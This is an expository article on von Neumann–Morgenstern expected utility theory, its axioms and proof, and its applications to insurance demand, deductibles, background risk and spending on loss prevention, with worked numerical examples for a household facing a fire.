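# Von Neumann–Morgenstern expected utility in the economics of insurance and security

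## What expected utility theory assumes

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics of how people choose between options with uncertain outcomes. Someone who follows it gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, they multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the products, then choose the option with the highest total. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed a version for money in 1738. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Economists have since used it to model how much insurance a household buys, what a firm spends on preventing losses and, more recently, how the owner of a computer network should defend it.

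Bernoulli's version of expected utility already contains a reason to buy insurance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives one of his examples, a ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. It makes sense for a rich man to buy the ticket for 9,000 ducats but not for a pauper, although the average prize is 10,000 ducats for both. Bernoulli's explanation was that each extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. He gave no reason for averaging utilities instead of doing something else with them. By the 1930s many economists doubted that numerical utilities existed and worked only with rankings of options. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also started from rankings, but derived numerical utilities from them.

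### Lotteries and the four axioms

In expected utility theory, a person ranks lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to one. Owning a house without fire insurance is a lottery, and so is running a business with an old firewall. Two lotteries L and N can be mixed to form a third, αL + (1−α)N, in which the person plays L with probability α and N otherwise. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives an example in which L yields three prizes with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and N yields the same prizes with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A 60:40 mixture of L and N then yields them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

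L ≽ M means that a person finds L at least as good as M, L ≻ M means that she finds L strictly better, and L ~ M means that she is indifferent between them. The axioms are four conditions on one person's ranking.

- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. A household can say whether it would sooner lose 500 for certain or face a 1% chance of losing 40,000, or else that it does not mind which.
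- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. A household that likes full cover at least as much as half cover, and half cover at least as much as none, likes full cover at least as much as none.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, there are probabilities α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αL + (1−α)N ≻ M ≻ βL + (1−β)N. No outcome is so bad that the smallest chance of it spoils everything else. The example in EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory*, a page in an online handbook for students, is that most people would cross town to collect $1,000, although the trip carries some tiny chance of a fatal accident.
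- Independence: if L ≻ M, then αL + (1−α)N ≻ αM + (1−α)N for any N and any α above 0 and up to 1, and the same goes for ties. Someone who prefers a new boiler to a new bicycle also prefers a 30% chance of the boiler to a 30% chance of the bicycle, when both tickets are otherwise blank.

Textbooks count these conditions differently. Wright (2014), in *Utility Theory*, lists six, partly because he states explicitly that the person cares only about the final probabilities, an assumption otherwise implicit in the notation for mixtures. Half a chance of a ticket that has half a chance of winning must be as good as a ticket with a quarter chance of winning the same prize. A gambler who enjoys the suspense of two draws breaks this condition, and no utilities assigned to the prizes will make the theory fit her unless the suspense counts as part of the prize.

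### From a ranking to numbers

The proof constructs the utility numbers from the person's indifferences. Suppose the outcomes are a finite number of wealth levels from 20,000 to 100,000. Completeness and transitivity guarantee a best and a worst outcome, here 100,000 and 20,000. Peterson points out in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* that, by independence, no lottery is then better than 100,000 for certain or worse than 20,000 for certain.

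A person can take 50,000 for certain or a gamble that pays 100,000, the best outcome, with probability α and 20,000, the worst, otherwise. She prefers the gamble at α = 1 and the sure sum at α = 0. Independence makes the gamble steadily more attractive as α rises, because raising α only swaps some chance of the worst outcome for the same chance of the best. So there is a single crossover point, where she must be indifferent. If she strictly preferred the gamble there, continuity implies that she would also prefer it at a slightly smaller α, so the crossover would be lower. Similar reasoning rules out a strict preference for the sure sum. The utility of 50,000 is defined as the crossover probability. By the same rule, the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0.

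Say the crossover for 50,000 comes at 0.57, and consider a ticket with a 40% chance of 50,000 and a 60% chance of 100,000. Independence lets the person replace the 50,000 on the ticket with the gamble she finds equally good, and the ticket as a whole stays exactly as good as before. After the replacement only the best and worst outcomes are left, and the chance of the best is 0.4 × 0.57 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.828. That is also the average of the two utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Wright's proof does the same thing in general: replace every outcome x on a ticket with its equivalent gamble, and the chance of the best outcome becomes

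EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The independence axiom allows each outcome in a lottery to be replaced with an equally good lottery between the best and worst outcomes. A higher chance of the best outcome is better, so L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). Without independence, the value of a 40% chance of 50,000 could depend on the lottery's other possible outcomes, and utilities could no longer simply be weighted by their probabilities.

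The choice of 0 and 1 for the ends of the scale was arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, her favourite, and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, which she likes least. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 3/4. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4, again three quarters of the way up. Once the two ends have their numbers, the traveller's indifferences determine all the others. Any two utility functions for the same person therefore satisfy v = a·u + b with a positive, as with degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit.

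Expected utility numbers summarise choices between gambles, and they do not measure how much satisfaction an outcome brings. If two households both have a utility of 0.57, we cannot tell from this which is better off. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that the statistician Leonard Savage warned readers in 1954 not to confuse these utilities with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations".

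Computers have since checked the theorem. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, formalised it in the proof assistant Isabelle and proved the axioms necessary and sufficient for an expected utility function to exist. Li proved existence and uniqueness in another proof assistant, Lean 4, but used a continuity axiom that is too strong because it also applies when the middle lottery ties with the best one. In that case it requires some mixture of the best and worst lotteries to be better than the best, which independence forbids. Taken literally, Li's axioms fit only a person who is indifferent between all lotteries. The strict version of continuity in the list above avoids this problem, and the Isabelle version must too, since Parsert and Kaliszyk proved that anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies their axioms.

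Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book never states the independence axiom, the main assumption of expected utility theory. Fishburn and Wakker explain in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* that the two men mixed whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of single lotteries. This takes for granted that replacing one lottery in a mixture with an equally good one leaves the mixture equally good. The mathematics was correct, but the missing axiom confused economists for years. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of it in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*, and Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the confusion in 1952.

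### Payoffs in games, and where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted these numbers for their theory of games. A player often cannot tell what her opponent will do, and may do best to choose her own move at random, so she faces a lottery and needs payoffs that she can meaningfully average. A ranking of outcomes is not enough for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She most likes being dry with free hands, then being dry with an umbrella, then being wet. If these outcomes score 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella averages 5 and leaving it averages 4. If they score 8, 4 and 2, taking it averages 4 and leaving it averages 4.4, so the better choice changes even though the ranking does not. The two sets of scores describe people who would accept different gambles,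 because being dry with an umbrella is halfway between the worst and best outcomes on the first scale but only a third of the way up on the second.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory takes probabilities as given, as they are for dice or a roulette wheel, but nobody states the odds of a fire, a burglary or a computer break-in. Savage extended the theory to such cases in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by inferring a person's probabilities from her bets. If she would rather win a prize in the event of a fire than win the same prize in the event of a flood, she considers a fire more likely. Savage gave axioms for preferences over acts and proved that a person who satisfies them behaves as if she had one definite set of probabilities and a utility function, and maximised expected utility. Wright illustrates the difference between known and unknown odds with a ticket that pays $5, $7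 or $9. If the three prizes are equally likely and two people offer different prices for the ticket, their utility functions for money must differ. If nobody states the odds, the different offers may equally come from different beliefs. Savage's extension requires a very rich set of imaginary acts, including, for every outcome, an act that produces it whatever happens. Critics quoted in the Stanford article ask what act could bring bliss to everyone even if a meteor wipes out humanity. Many people also treat unknown odds differently from known ones, which Savage's axioms do not allow.

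### Risk aversion, and a household with a house to lose

The theorem doesn't restrict the shape of the utility function for money, but insurance models assume that it is concave, meaning that each extra unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before. A concave curve lies above the straight line between any two of its points. For a lottery with two outcomes, the height of the line at the average wealth is the lottery's expected utility, and the height of the curve there is the utility of having the average for certain. The curve is higher, so the person prefers the certain average. Economists call this preference risk aversion, and under expected utility it is equivalent to having a concave utility function. Someone with a straight-line utility function cares only about averages, and someone with a convex one would pay to take risks.

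Consider a household with total wealth of 100,000, most of it in the house, and a 5% chance over the coming year of a fire that destroys 80,000. Let its utility be the natural logarithm of wealth, the form that Bernoulli himself favoured. Without insurance its expected utility is

0.95 × ln 100,000 + 0.05 × ln 20,000 ≈ 10.9373 + 0.4952 = 11.4325.

The household's certainty equivalent, the sure sum with the same utility as its uninsured position, is e^11.4325, or about 92,270. Full insurance at a premium P leaves the household with 100,000 − P whether or not there is a fire, so it gains from buying at any premium below about 7,730. The average loss is 5% of 80,000, or 4,000. This is the actuarially fair premium, at which the insurer collects on average just what it pays out. The household would therefore pay up to about 3,730 above the fair premium to be rid of the risk.

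Rescaling the same logarithm so that 20,000 has utility 0 and 100,000 has utility 1 gives 50,000 a utility of about 0.57, the figure in the proof. This household would therefore give up a sure 50,000 only for a gamble between 20,000 and 100,000 with an expected value above 65,000.

How risk-averse is that? The second derivative u″ measures how sharply the utility curve bends, but it will not do as a measure of attitude, since doubling every utility doubles u″ and changes no choice. Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, working separately in the 1960s, divided by the slope to remove the arbitrary unit:

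A(w) = −u″(w) / u′(w).

For a small risk with variance σ², a person will pay approximately ½σ²A(w) above the fair premium, where w is her average wealth. With logarithmic utility A(w) = 1/w, so she becomes less averse to a risk of a given size as her wealth grows. If the household were ten times as rich, with 1,000,000, it would pay only about 4,160 to insure against the same fire, barely more than the average loss.

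The approximation needs some caution in insurance, because a single number for risk aversion describes small gambles well but valuing large losses requires the whole utility curve. For a 5% chance of losing 1,000, it puts the amount above the fair premium at 24 cents, which is correct to the cent. For the 80,000 fire, it gives about 1,580, less than half of the true 3,730, because the fire reduces the household's wealth to a level where the logarithm curves far more sharply than it does near 96,000.

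### Advice and prediction

The figure of 7,730 can be read normatively, as advice that a household that accepts the axioms and has this utility function should buy full cover at 7,000 and refuse it at 8,000, or descriptively, as a forecast that it will do so. Economists have used the theory both ways. Moscati (2016), in *Retrospectives*, dates its dominance in their analysis of individual choice under risk from the early 1950s to about 1990. Experiments in which people regularly violate independence count against the forecast, but they do not show that those people chose well. Even for someone who satisfies every axiom, the theorem establishes only that she chooses as if she averaged utilities, not that she has such numbers in her head or ought to consult any.

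An older defence of expected utility theory appeals to the long run instead of the axioms. If a person faces the same gamble many times, with independent results, the law of large numbers implies that their average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value, so maximising expected value is good policy. This argument suits an insurer with ten thousand similar fire policies, as long as the fires are independent. It does not suit a household, which owns one house and may never have a second fire. The household also cannot simply add up utilities across repeated gambles, because a second million is worth less to it than the first. The case for a household maximising expected utility therefore has to rest on the axioms.

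The argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can be exploited. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with C, she pays a cent to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She has C again but is three cents poorer, and a trader can repeat this until she runs out of money. The best-known case against transitivity is the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. A man wears a device with a dial from 0 to 1,000 that can only be turned up, and he receives $10,000 for each step. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so it seems reasonable for him to prefer each setting to the one before. Yet setting 1,000 is agony, and he would prefer setting 0 to it. It is hard to construct a similar case for premiums and repair bills, where every outcome is a sum of money.

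Completeness is harder to defend. Some economists define preference as whatever a person chooses, and since she must choose something, completeness holds automatically. If preference is a judgement, people plainly lack some preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people able to read with two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers require only that a person could fill in her missing preferences without violating the other axioms. Money losses are easy to compare, but a hospital weighing the cost of a firewall against the exposure of its patients' records faces a choice more like the encyclopedia's example.

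Independence has been the most disputed assumption. Von Neumann and Morgenstern justified it on the grounds that only one outcome of a lottery can occur. A left shoe is more useful to someone who also has the right one, but someone with a half chance of L and a half chance of N will never have both, so N cannot make L more or less useful to her. Fishburn and Wakker report that in 1950 Savage began to win over Paul Samuelson, at first a severe critic of expected utility, with the argument from exploitation, but that Samuelson found von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument more persuasive.

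One argument for the independence axiom is that someone who violates it can be exploited. Suppose a person prefers L to M, yet prefers a coin toss between M and N to a coin toss between L and N. She holds the toss between L and N, and pays a dollar to exchange it for the other. If the coin gives her N, she has N less a dollar. If it gives her M, she pays a second dollar to swap M for L, and has L less two dollars. In both cases she would have been better off keeping her original toss.

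The argument assumes that she takes each offer as it comes. She could instead look ahead, see that the second swap undoes the first, and decline to start, or she could make the first swap and stick to it when the coin lands. Several theorists in the 1980s and 1990s took this approach. They split independence into separate principles about choices made in sequence and dropped the one they found least convincing. The drawback, as Wakker (1988) pointed out in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, is that anyone who violates independence will, in some situation, prefer not to receive information. The person in the example would rather commit to M before the toss than choose after learning the result, because she knows she would then choose L.

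## How much insurance to buy at a given price

The household with wealth of 100,000 and a 5% chance of an 80,000 fire would pay up to about 7,730 for full cover. Insurers usually let buyers choose how much cover to buy, so the household could instead insure half the loss, or nine tenths of it. In the 1960s, economists worked out how a buyer should choose. Loubergé and Dionne (2024), in *Developments in Risk and Insurance Economics*, trace the field back to six papers, three of which, by Karl Borch, Kenneth Arrow and Jan Mossin, deal with the shape and amount of cover.

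### One house and one possible fire

Let W be the household's wealth, X the loss, p its probability, C the amount of cover and q the price of a unit of cover. The household pays the premium qC whether or not there is a fire, and receives C if there is one. Its expected utility is

(1 − p)·u(W − qC) + p·u(W − X + (1 − q)C).

One more unit of cover costs q in a year without a fire and brings in 1 − q, net of its own price, in a year with one. The household should go on buying until the two effects on expected utility balance:

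(1 − p)·q·u′(W − qC) = p·(1 − q)·u′(W − X + (1 − q)C).

At the actuarially fair price, q = p, the probabilities cancel and marginal utility must be the same with and without a fire. A risk-averse person's marginal utility falls as her wealth rises, so her wealth must also be the same in both cases, which means she buys full cover.

Insurers have to pay for selling policies, handling claims and holding capital, so they charge more than the fair price. Suppose this loading is proportional to the fair premium, so that q is above p. At full cover, buying one more unit changes the household's expected utility by (p − q)·u′, which is negative, so the household gains by cutting back. Economists remember Mossin's *Aspects of Rational Insurance Purchasing* (1968, reprinted 1992) for showing that a risk-averse buyer takes full cover at a fair price and partial cover at a loaded one. Vernon Smith had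 published the same result in the same journal earlier in 1968.

With a 20% loading, cover costs the household 6 cents per unit instead of 5. The balance condition then requires marginal utility after a fire to be 0.95 × 0.06 / (0.05 × 0.94) ≈ 1.213 times marginal utility without one. With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1/w, so wealth without a fire must be 1.213 times wealth after one:

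100,000 − 0.06C = 1.213 × (20,000 + 0.94C).

At this loading, the solution is C ≈ 63,100, for a premium of about 3,790. The household ends the year with about 96,200 if nothing happens and 79,300 if the house burns down.

| Loading | Price per unit of cover | Cover bought | Share of the loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 cents | 80,000 | 100% | 4,000 |
| 10% | 5.5 cents | 70,800 | 89% | 3,890 |
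| 20% | 6 cents | 63,100 | 79% | 3,790 |
| 50% | 7.5 cents | 46,100 | 58% | 3,460 |
| 100% | 10 cents | 28,900 | 36% | 2,890 |

The household stops buying only when the price reaches about 21 cents, more than four times the fair price. At a price above the fair one, a more risk-averse household buys more cover, but never full cover. A household with utility −1/w², which is three times as risk-averse as the logarithm at every level of wealth, would buy about 74,000 at the 20% loading.

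Even a very cautious person would leave some of the loss uncovered at this price. The last 1,000 of cover costs 60 and pays out 50 on average, so its loading is 10, the same as on the first 1,000. But the household would pay only about 24 cents above the fair premium to avoid so small a risk.

In the model, choosing the best partial cover over full cover also gains the household only a small amount, about 90. Its certainty equivalent is about 92,270 with no insurance, 95,200 with full cover at 4,800 and 95,290 with the best partial cover.

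### Why the best contract has a deductible

When losses vary in size, a policy with partial cover might, for example, pay 80% of every loss, everything up to a limit, or everything above the first few thousand. Arrow showed in 1963 that the last of these is best for the buyer if the premium depends only on the policy's average payout, as under a proportional loading. The buyer bears losses up to a fixed amount, the deductible, and the insurer pays everything beyond it.

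Suppose the household faces a 4% chance of a kitchen fire costing 20,000 and a 1% chance of a large fire costing 80,000. A policy that pays half of any loss pays out 800 a year on average, and at a 20% loading it costs 960. After the premium, the household has 89,040 if it has the kitchen fire and 59,040 if it has the large fire, when an extra unit of money is worth about 50% more to it. Because the large fire is a quarter as likely, cutting the payment for a kitchen fire by one unit allows the payment for the large fire to rise by four without changing the average payout or the premium. The household then gets more money when it needs it more.

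The household can keep improving its policy in this way until its wealth is the same after either fire. This happens with a deductible of 16,000, which leaves it with 83,040 and raises the certainty equivalent of its position by about 60 for the same premium. The argument works for any number of loss sizes. If a policy pays anything after one loss, and another loss would leave the buyer poorer, she does better to move some of the payment to the second loss. The best policy therefore sets a minimum for her wealth and pays only enough to bring her up to it.

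Arrow's theorem does not say how large the deductible should be. Jacques Drèze found a link between its size and the buyer's risk aversion, which Flåm (2002), in *Full Coverage for Minor, Recurrent Losses?*, states as

R ≥ (l / (1 + l)) × (Y / D).

Here l is the loading, D the deductible, Y the buyer's wealth after paying the premium and the whole deductible, and R her relative risk aversion, which is A(w) multiplied by wealth. In the single-fire example, the deductible is the uncovered 16,900, and the formula gives a lower bound of 0.78 on R. Logarithmic utility satisfies this bound because its R is 1. But a household with a Y of 95,000 that chose a deductible of 1,000 at the same loading would need an R of at least 16. The bound goes to infinity as D shrinks to zero. The proof requires marginal utility to be convex, as it is for the logarithm, although Flåm presents the formula as valid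 for any concave utility function.

Whether a deductible is optimal depends on the insurer's costs. Huberman, Mayers and Smith (1983), in *Optimal Insurance Policy Indemnity Schedules*, showed that deductibles are not optimal when administrative costs include a fixed part and economies of scale. Cover then gets cheaper per unit as the claim grows, so the buyer should bear a smaller amount of the loss as it gets larger. Under such a policy, the owner of a damaged house could gain by making the damage worse. Huberman, Mayers and Smith suggested that insurers use ordinary deductibles to control this form of moral hazard (the tendency of insured people to take less care).

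Arrow assumed that the insurer was indifferent to risk when he argued for full cover above the deductible. If the insurer is risk-averse too, a rule that Borch proved in the early 1960s applies: in an efficient contract, the ratio of the two parties' marginal utilities is the same whatever the loss. Otherwise they could both gain by moving money between a small-loss year and a large-loss year. So each party bears part of every additional unit of loss, in proportion to its risk tolerance, 1/A(w). If both have logarithmic utility and the insurer has nine times the household's wealth, the insurer bears 90% of each extra unit and the household 10%. The same rule applies to a pool of many parties, each of which takes a share of the total loss. Losses from independent fires nearly average out in a large pool, but a loss that hits everyone at once does not, and the members can only divide it. Adding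 a proportional loading to Borch's model gives a contract with a deductible and shared losses above it.

### Full cover at a loaded price

Mossin's result implies that nobody should buy full cover at a loaded price, and nearly all prices are loaded. Yet Loubergé and Dionne observe that people taking out a policy do not generally insist on partial cover. Flåm gives two examples of full cover for small losses: some bicycle shops sell full theft insurance, and in 2002 Norwegian employees could stay home sick on full pay without a doctor's certificate for up to eight days in a row and 24 days a year.

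One reply is that the loading may be a lump sum. If the insurer charges a fixed fee of 800 plus the fair 5 cents per unit, extra cover is fairly priced, so the household should buy either full cover or none. It would buy full cover, because the total of 4,800 is well below the 7,730 it would be willing to pay. But the costs of settling claims and holding capital rise with the amount of cover, and even a small proportional loading brings back Mossin's result. If 600 of the 800 is a fixed fee and the other 200 is spread over the units of cover, the household buys about 75,200. Fixed costs therefore help to explain why people buy nearly full cover, but not why they buy full cover.

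Economists have put more work into a second reply, which is that Mossin's buyer has only one risk, whereas real people have many, some of them uninsurable. Neil Doherty and Harris Schlesinger showed in 1983 that an uninsurable background risk can make full cover optimal at a loaded price if it tends to strike at the same time as the insured loss. Ramaswami and Roe (1989), in *Incompleteness in Insurance*, give a short derivation for a model in which each risk has two outcomes and the losses add together. At a fair price, a buyer with full cover gains from buying more if the uninsurable loss is more likely when the insured loss occurs than when it doesn't, and from buying less if it is less likely.

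At a loaded price, the household will insure fully only if the link between fire and uninsurable losses is strong enough to outweigh the loading. A fire might also cost the household money that no policy covers, such as income from work done at home. With a 20% loading, the household would insure the full 80,000 if every fire also caused an uninsurable loss of about 16,700, or if each fire carried a 46% chance of an uninsurable loss of 30,000. If the household also had a 10% chance of losing that 30,000 in a year without a fire, the chance after a fire would have to be 58%.

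A household that loses 96,700 in a fire and insures 80,000 of it is still partly uninsured, as Mossin's result predicts. It looks fully insured only if the house is the only loss counted.

A background risk unrelated to fire cannot make full cover the best choice at a loaded price. At full cover, the risk raises expected marginal utility equally with and without a fire, so the household still gains by cutting back. The risk can raise the best amount of cover somewhat, for example from 63,100 to about 66,350 if the household also faces an even chance of gaining or losing 30,000.

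Other kinds of background risk reduce cover. Ramaswami and Roe studied risks that multiply rather than add, as when a farmer can insure the size of the harvest but not its price. An insured farmer's worst year has a large harvest and a low price, because she pays the premium, gets no payout and earns little from the crop. If her marginal utility is convex, she insures less than the average value of the lost harvest even at a fair price. The insurer may also fail to pay. Hau, in *A note on insurance coverage in incomplete markets*, showed that when this risk is independent of the loss, the buyer should take less than full cover at a fair price, where full cover means enough to remove all risk when the insurer pays its average share of claims. Hofmann, Hafen and Nell (2019) found that limited liability, which spares people part of a ruinous loss, can weaken or even reverse the effect of a correlated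 background risk.

How much cover is worth buying therefore depends on which risks occur together, and this has to be checked for each policy. Flåm examined sick pay. An employer who falls ill may lose more than her own earnings, because her staff work less well without her, and this would justify full cover. For an employee, the second risk has the opposite effect, if anything, because a mild illness sometimes leaves him well enough to enjoy a day at home, which partly makes up for the lost wage. Full cover would then be worth buying only below the fair price, and Flåm concluded that employees regard sick pay as subsidised. The background-risk reply is convincing for a house fire that also stops someone's work, but it is hard to see what uninsurable loss would accompany the theft of a bicycle.

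A simpler possibility is that buyers overestimate the risk. A household that put the chance of fire at 6% would consider 6 cents per dollar of cover a fair price and buy full cover. This is consistent with expected utility, but some belief about the risk would justify almost any amount of cover, so overestimation explains the choice only if there is separate evidence of what the household believes.

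For moderate loadings and large losses, the prediction is less wrong than it seems. In the model, the household does best to leave about a fifth of its loss uncovered, but buying full cover instead costs it the equivalent of 90 a year, which many people would pay to avoid thinking about fires. Full cover of small losses at a high loading is harder to justify, and the field data on deductibles contain many choices close to that.

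### Richer buyers

Mossin also showed that if absolute risk aversion falls as people get richer, as most economists believe, a richer person facing the same loss at the same loaded price should buy less cover. If the household had another 100,000 in the bank and the same house, it would buy about 45,400 of cover at the 20% loading instead of 63,100. With total wealth above 456,000, it would buy none. Insurance would then be an inferior good, meaning one that people buy less of as their incomes rise.

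Loubergé and Dionne point out that insurers would then flourish in poor countries and decline in rich ones, which is not what happens. They also cite a 2010 review that found that higher income is associated with more insurance of all kinds.

Mossin held the possible loss fixed as wealth grew, but people who get richer usually buy larger houses and better cars, so they have more to lose. For the household at a 20% loading, cover rises with wealth as long as more than about 18% of any extra wealth goes into the house. If its wealth doubles to 200,000 and the possible loss rises only from 80,000 to 100,000, it buys about 65,600 of cover, slightly more than before. If the possible loss also doubles, the cover doubles too. Jack and Donald Meyer proved more generally in 2004 that when people hold insurable and safe assets in fixed proportions, richer people buy more insurance as long as relative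 risk aversion does not fall with wealth. In models where people choose the risky asset and the insurance together, greater wealth can raise or lower the amount of insurance they buy.

This can explain why rich countries have large insurance industries, but not all the insurance choices of rich people. *Wealth and Insurance Choices* (Gropper and Kuhnen, 2025) uses administrative records of 63,000 people in the United States over 2.5 million person-months. Wealthier people had better life insurance cover, even after controlling for the amount their dependents would need to live on. Mossin's model predicts the opposite. The pattern remained after controlling for risk preferences, wishes to leave money to heirs, prices, background risk, education, employment and access to cash. An earlier version of the paper reported the same pattern for property insurance, and found that the pattern held within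 individual people's records as well as between people.

Adding saving to the model does not obviously help. Safe assets can substitute for insurance, and Christian Gollier's 2003 model implies that wealthy people should build up a reserve and avoid paying loadings, while people who cannot borrow should insure widely. Gropper and Kuhnen read their findings as support for theories in which insurance smooths spending over time as well as between good and bad outcomes. Because a premium is due now and a payout may come years later, buying cover is a greater sacrifice for someone short of money today. Expected utility theory can accommodate this by letting utility depend on spending in each period, but Mossin's one-period model leaves it out.

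### Without the independence axiom

All these results assume expected utility. In 1995, Mark Machina asked which of them still hold without the independence axiom. He assumed only that preferences are smooth, meaning that a small change in a lottery changes how much a person values it only slightly and predictably. Near any one lottery, such a person ranks small changes almost as if she were maximising expected utility. Machina called the utility function that describes these rankings her local utility function. It can differ from one lottery to another, which the independence axiom rules out.

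Mossin's result still holds without expected utility because its proof concerns only a small change in cover. A buyer with full cover has the same wealth whatever happens. If she gives up one unit of cover, the change in value is still (q − p) times a marginal utility, which now comes from the local utility function at that certain wealth. This change is positive whenever the price is loaded. Borch's rule holds in the same way, with local marginal utilities on both sides. Finding the best amount of partial cover requires another assumption, because without concave expected utility the balance condition might give a minimum. Machina concluded that most, but not all, of the classical results are robust.

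Arrow's deductible theorem requires even weaker assumptions. Shifting insurance payments from small losses to large ones, while keeping the average payment the same, makes wealth less spread out. Anyone who dislikes extra spread around the same average will prefer this, whether or not she maximizes expected utility. Schlesinger's *Insurance Demand Without the Expected-Utility Paradigm* (1997) proves the theorem assuming only this kind of risk aversion, and shows that it also holds with an uninsurable background risk.

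Schlesinger had to state Mossin's result in a slightly weaker form because preferences may not be smooth. Some alternatives to expected utility have a kink where wealth is certain, so even a very small risk has a noticeable cost. Probability weighting, the tendency to choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are, can produce such a kink. Suppose a household gives a 5% chance of fire a weight of 7%. At a 20% loading, giving up a dollar of cover from full insurance saves the household 6 cents but costs it 7 cents by its own weighting. It will therefore keep full cover at that loading, and at any other up to 40%.

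## Paying to make a loss less likely

So far the household has taken the chance of fire and the damage it would cause as given, and has only decided how much of the loss to insure. It could also install sprinklers to limit the damage, or replace its old wiring to make a fire less likely. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker gave the first rigorous economic analysis of both in a 1972 paper, *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*. In their terms, the sprinklers are self-insurance, the wiring is self-protection, and a policy bought from an insurer is market insurance. Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, applies the same distinction to computer security, classifying backups and recovery plans as self-insurance, and firewalls and training against fraudulent emails as self-protection.

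Self-insurance works much like an insurance policy. Suppose sprinklers cost 1,000 and cut the damage from a fire from 80,000 to 60,000. The household is 1,000 poorer in a year without a fire and has 39,000 instead of 20,000 after one. A policy that paid 20,000 for a premium of 1,000, the fair price at a 5% chance of fire, would have the same effect. With logarithmic utility, the sprinklers raise the household's certainty equivalent from 92,270 to about 94,500. A more risk-averse household would value them more, because it values money after a fire even more highly relative to money in a normal year.

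Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt proved in 1985 that greater risk aversion raises spending on self-insurance in general but may lower spending on self-protection.

### How much to spend on prevention

Let w be wealth, L the loss, e the amount spent on self-protection and p(e) the probability of loss, which falls as e rises. The household chooses e to maximise

p(e)·u(w − e − L) + (1 − p(e))·u(w − e).

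At the best positive amount,

−p′(e)·[u(w − e) − u(w − e − L)] = p(e)·u′(w − e − L) + (1 − p(e))·u′(w − e).

The left side is the benefit of the last unit spent, which is the reduction in the probability of loss, −p′(e), times the utility gap between a year without a fire and a year with one. The right side is the cost of that unit. The household spends it whether or not there is a fire, so the cost is the household's average marginal utility over the two cases.

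Suppose every 1,000 spent on protecting the house halves the chance of fire, from 5% to 2.5%, then to 1.25%. A risk-neutral household, which cares only about averages, spends about 1,470, the point where one more unit would reduce its average loss by only one unit. This leaves a 1.8% chance of fire. The household with logarithmic utility spends about 2,480 and leaves a 0.9% chance. A household with utility −1/w², which is three times as risk-averse, spends about 5,800 and leaves a 0.09% chance.

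These figures suggest that more cautious people spend more on prevention, as most of us would expect. The pattern depends on fire being unlikely.

### Why a more risk-averse person may spend less

Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, gives a compact version of Dionne and Eeckhoudt's argument. It compares two people, the second more risk-averse than the first, at the level of spending that is best for the first. Because utility scales are arbitrary, we can stretch and shift the second person's until both assign the same utilities to final wealth with and without the loss. The utility gap between the two outcomes is then the same for both people, and so is the benefit of spending one more unit.

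Spending an extra unit lowers the two people's expected utility by different amounts. The second person's utility curve bends more, so between the same two end points it is steeper at low wealth and flatter at high wealth. Giving up a unit therefore hurts her more than the first person if the loss happens and less if it doesn't. The second effect outweighs the first when the loss is unlikely, so she spends more than the first person in that case and less when the loss is likely.

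This happens because self-protection takes the same amount of money from good years and bad ones and leaves the size of the loss unchanged, as Ehrlich and Becker had already noticed. Insurance, by contrast, moves money from good years to bad ones. If the house burns down anyway, the household that spent 2,480 on prevention is left with 17,520 instead of 20,000. McGuire, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1991) conclude in *Paying to Improve Your Chances* that a more risk-averse person who spends more is taking a greater risk, because spending more worsens the worst possible outcome.

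In 2009, Liu, Rettenmaier and Saving studied cases in which the buyer pays only on success, as with a lawyer who collects a fee only after winning. This payment scheme removes the puzzle because the cost falls entirely on the good outcome, where the more risk-averse person's utility curve is flatter. By the argument above, she spends more whatever the probability of losing.

### Downside risk

Peter's example separates this effect from ordinary risk aversion. Someone with wealth of 200 faces a 65% chance of losing 100, and can pay 30 to cut the chance to 35%. The table compares this with a milder case, in which the same person can pay 5 to cut a 10% chance of the same loss to 5%. Skewness measures how lopsided a lottery is, and is positive when the rarer outcome is the good one and negative when it is the bad one.

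| | 65% chance, no prevention | Cut to 35% for 30 | 10% chance, no prevention | Cut to 5% for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth after a loss | 100 | 70 | 100 | 95 |
| Wealth without a loss | 200 | 170 | 200 | 195 |
| Average wealth | 135 | 135 | 190 | 190 |
| Variance | 2,275 | 2,275 | 900 | 475 |
| Skewness | +0.63 | −0.63 | −2.67 | −4.13 |
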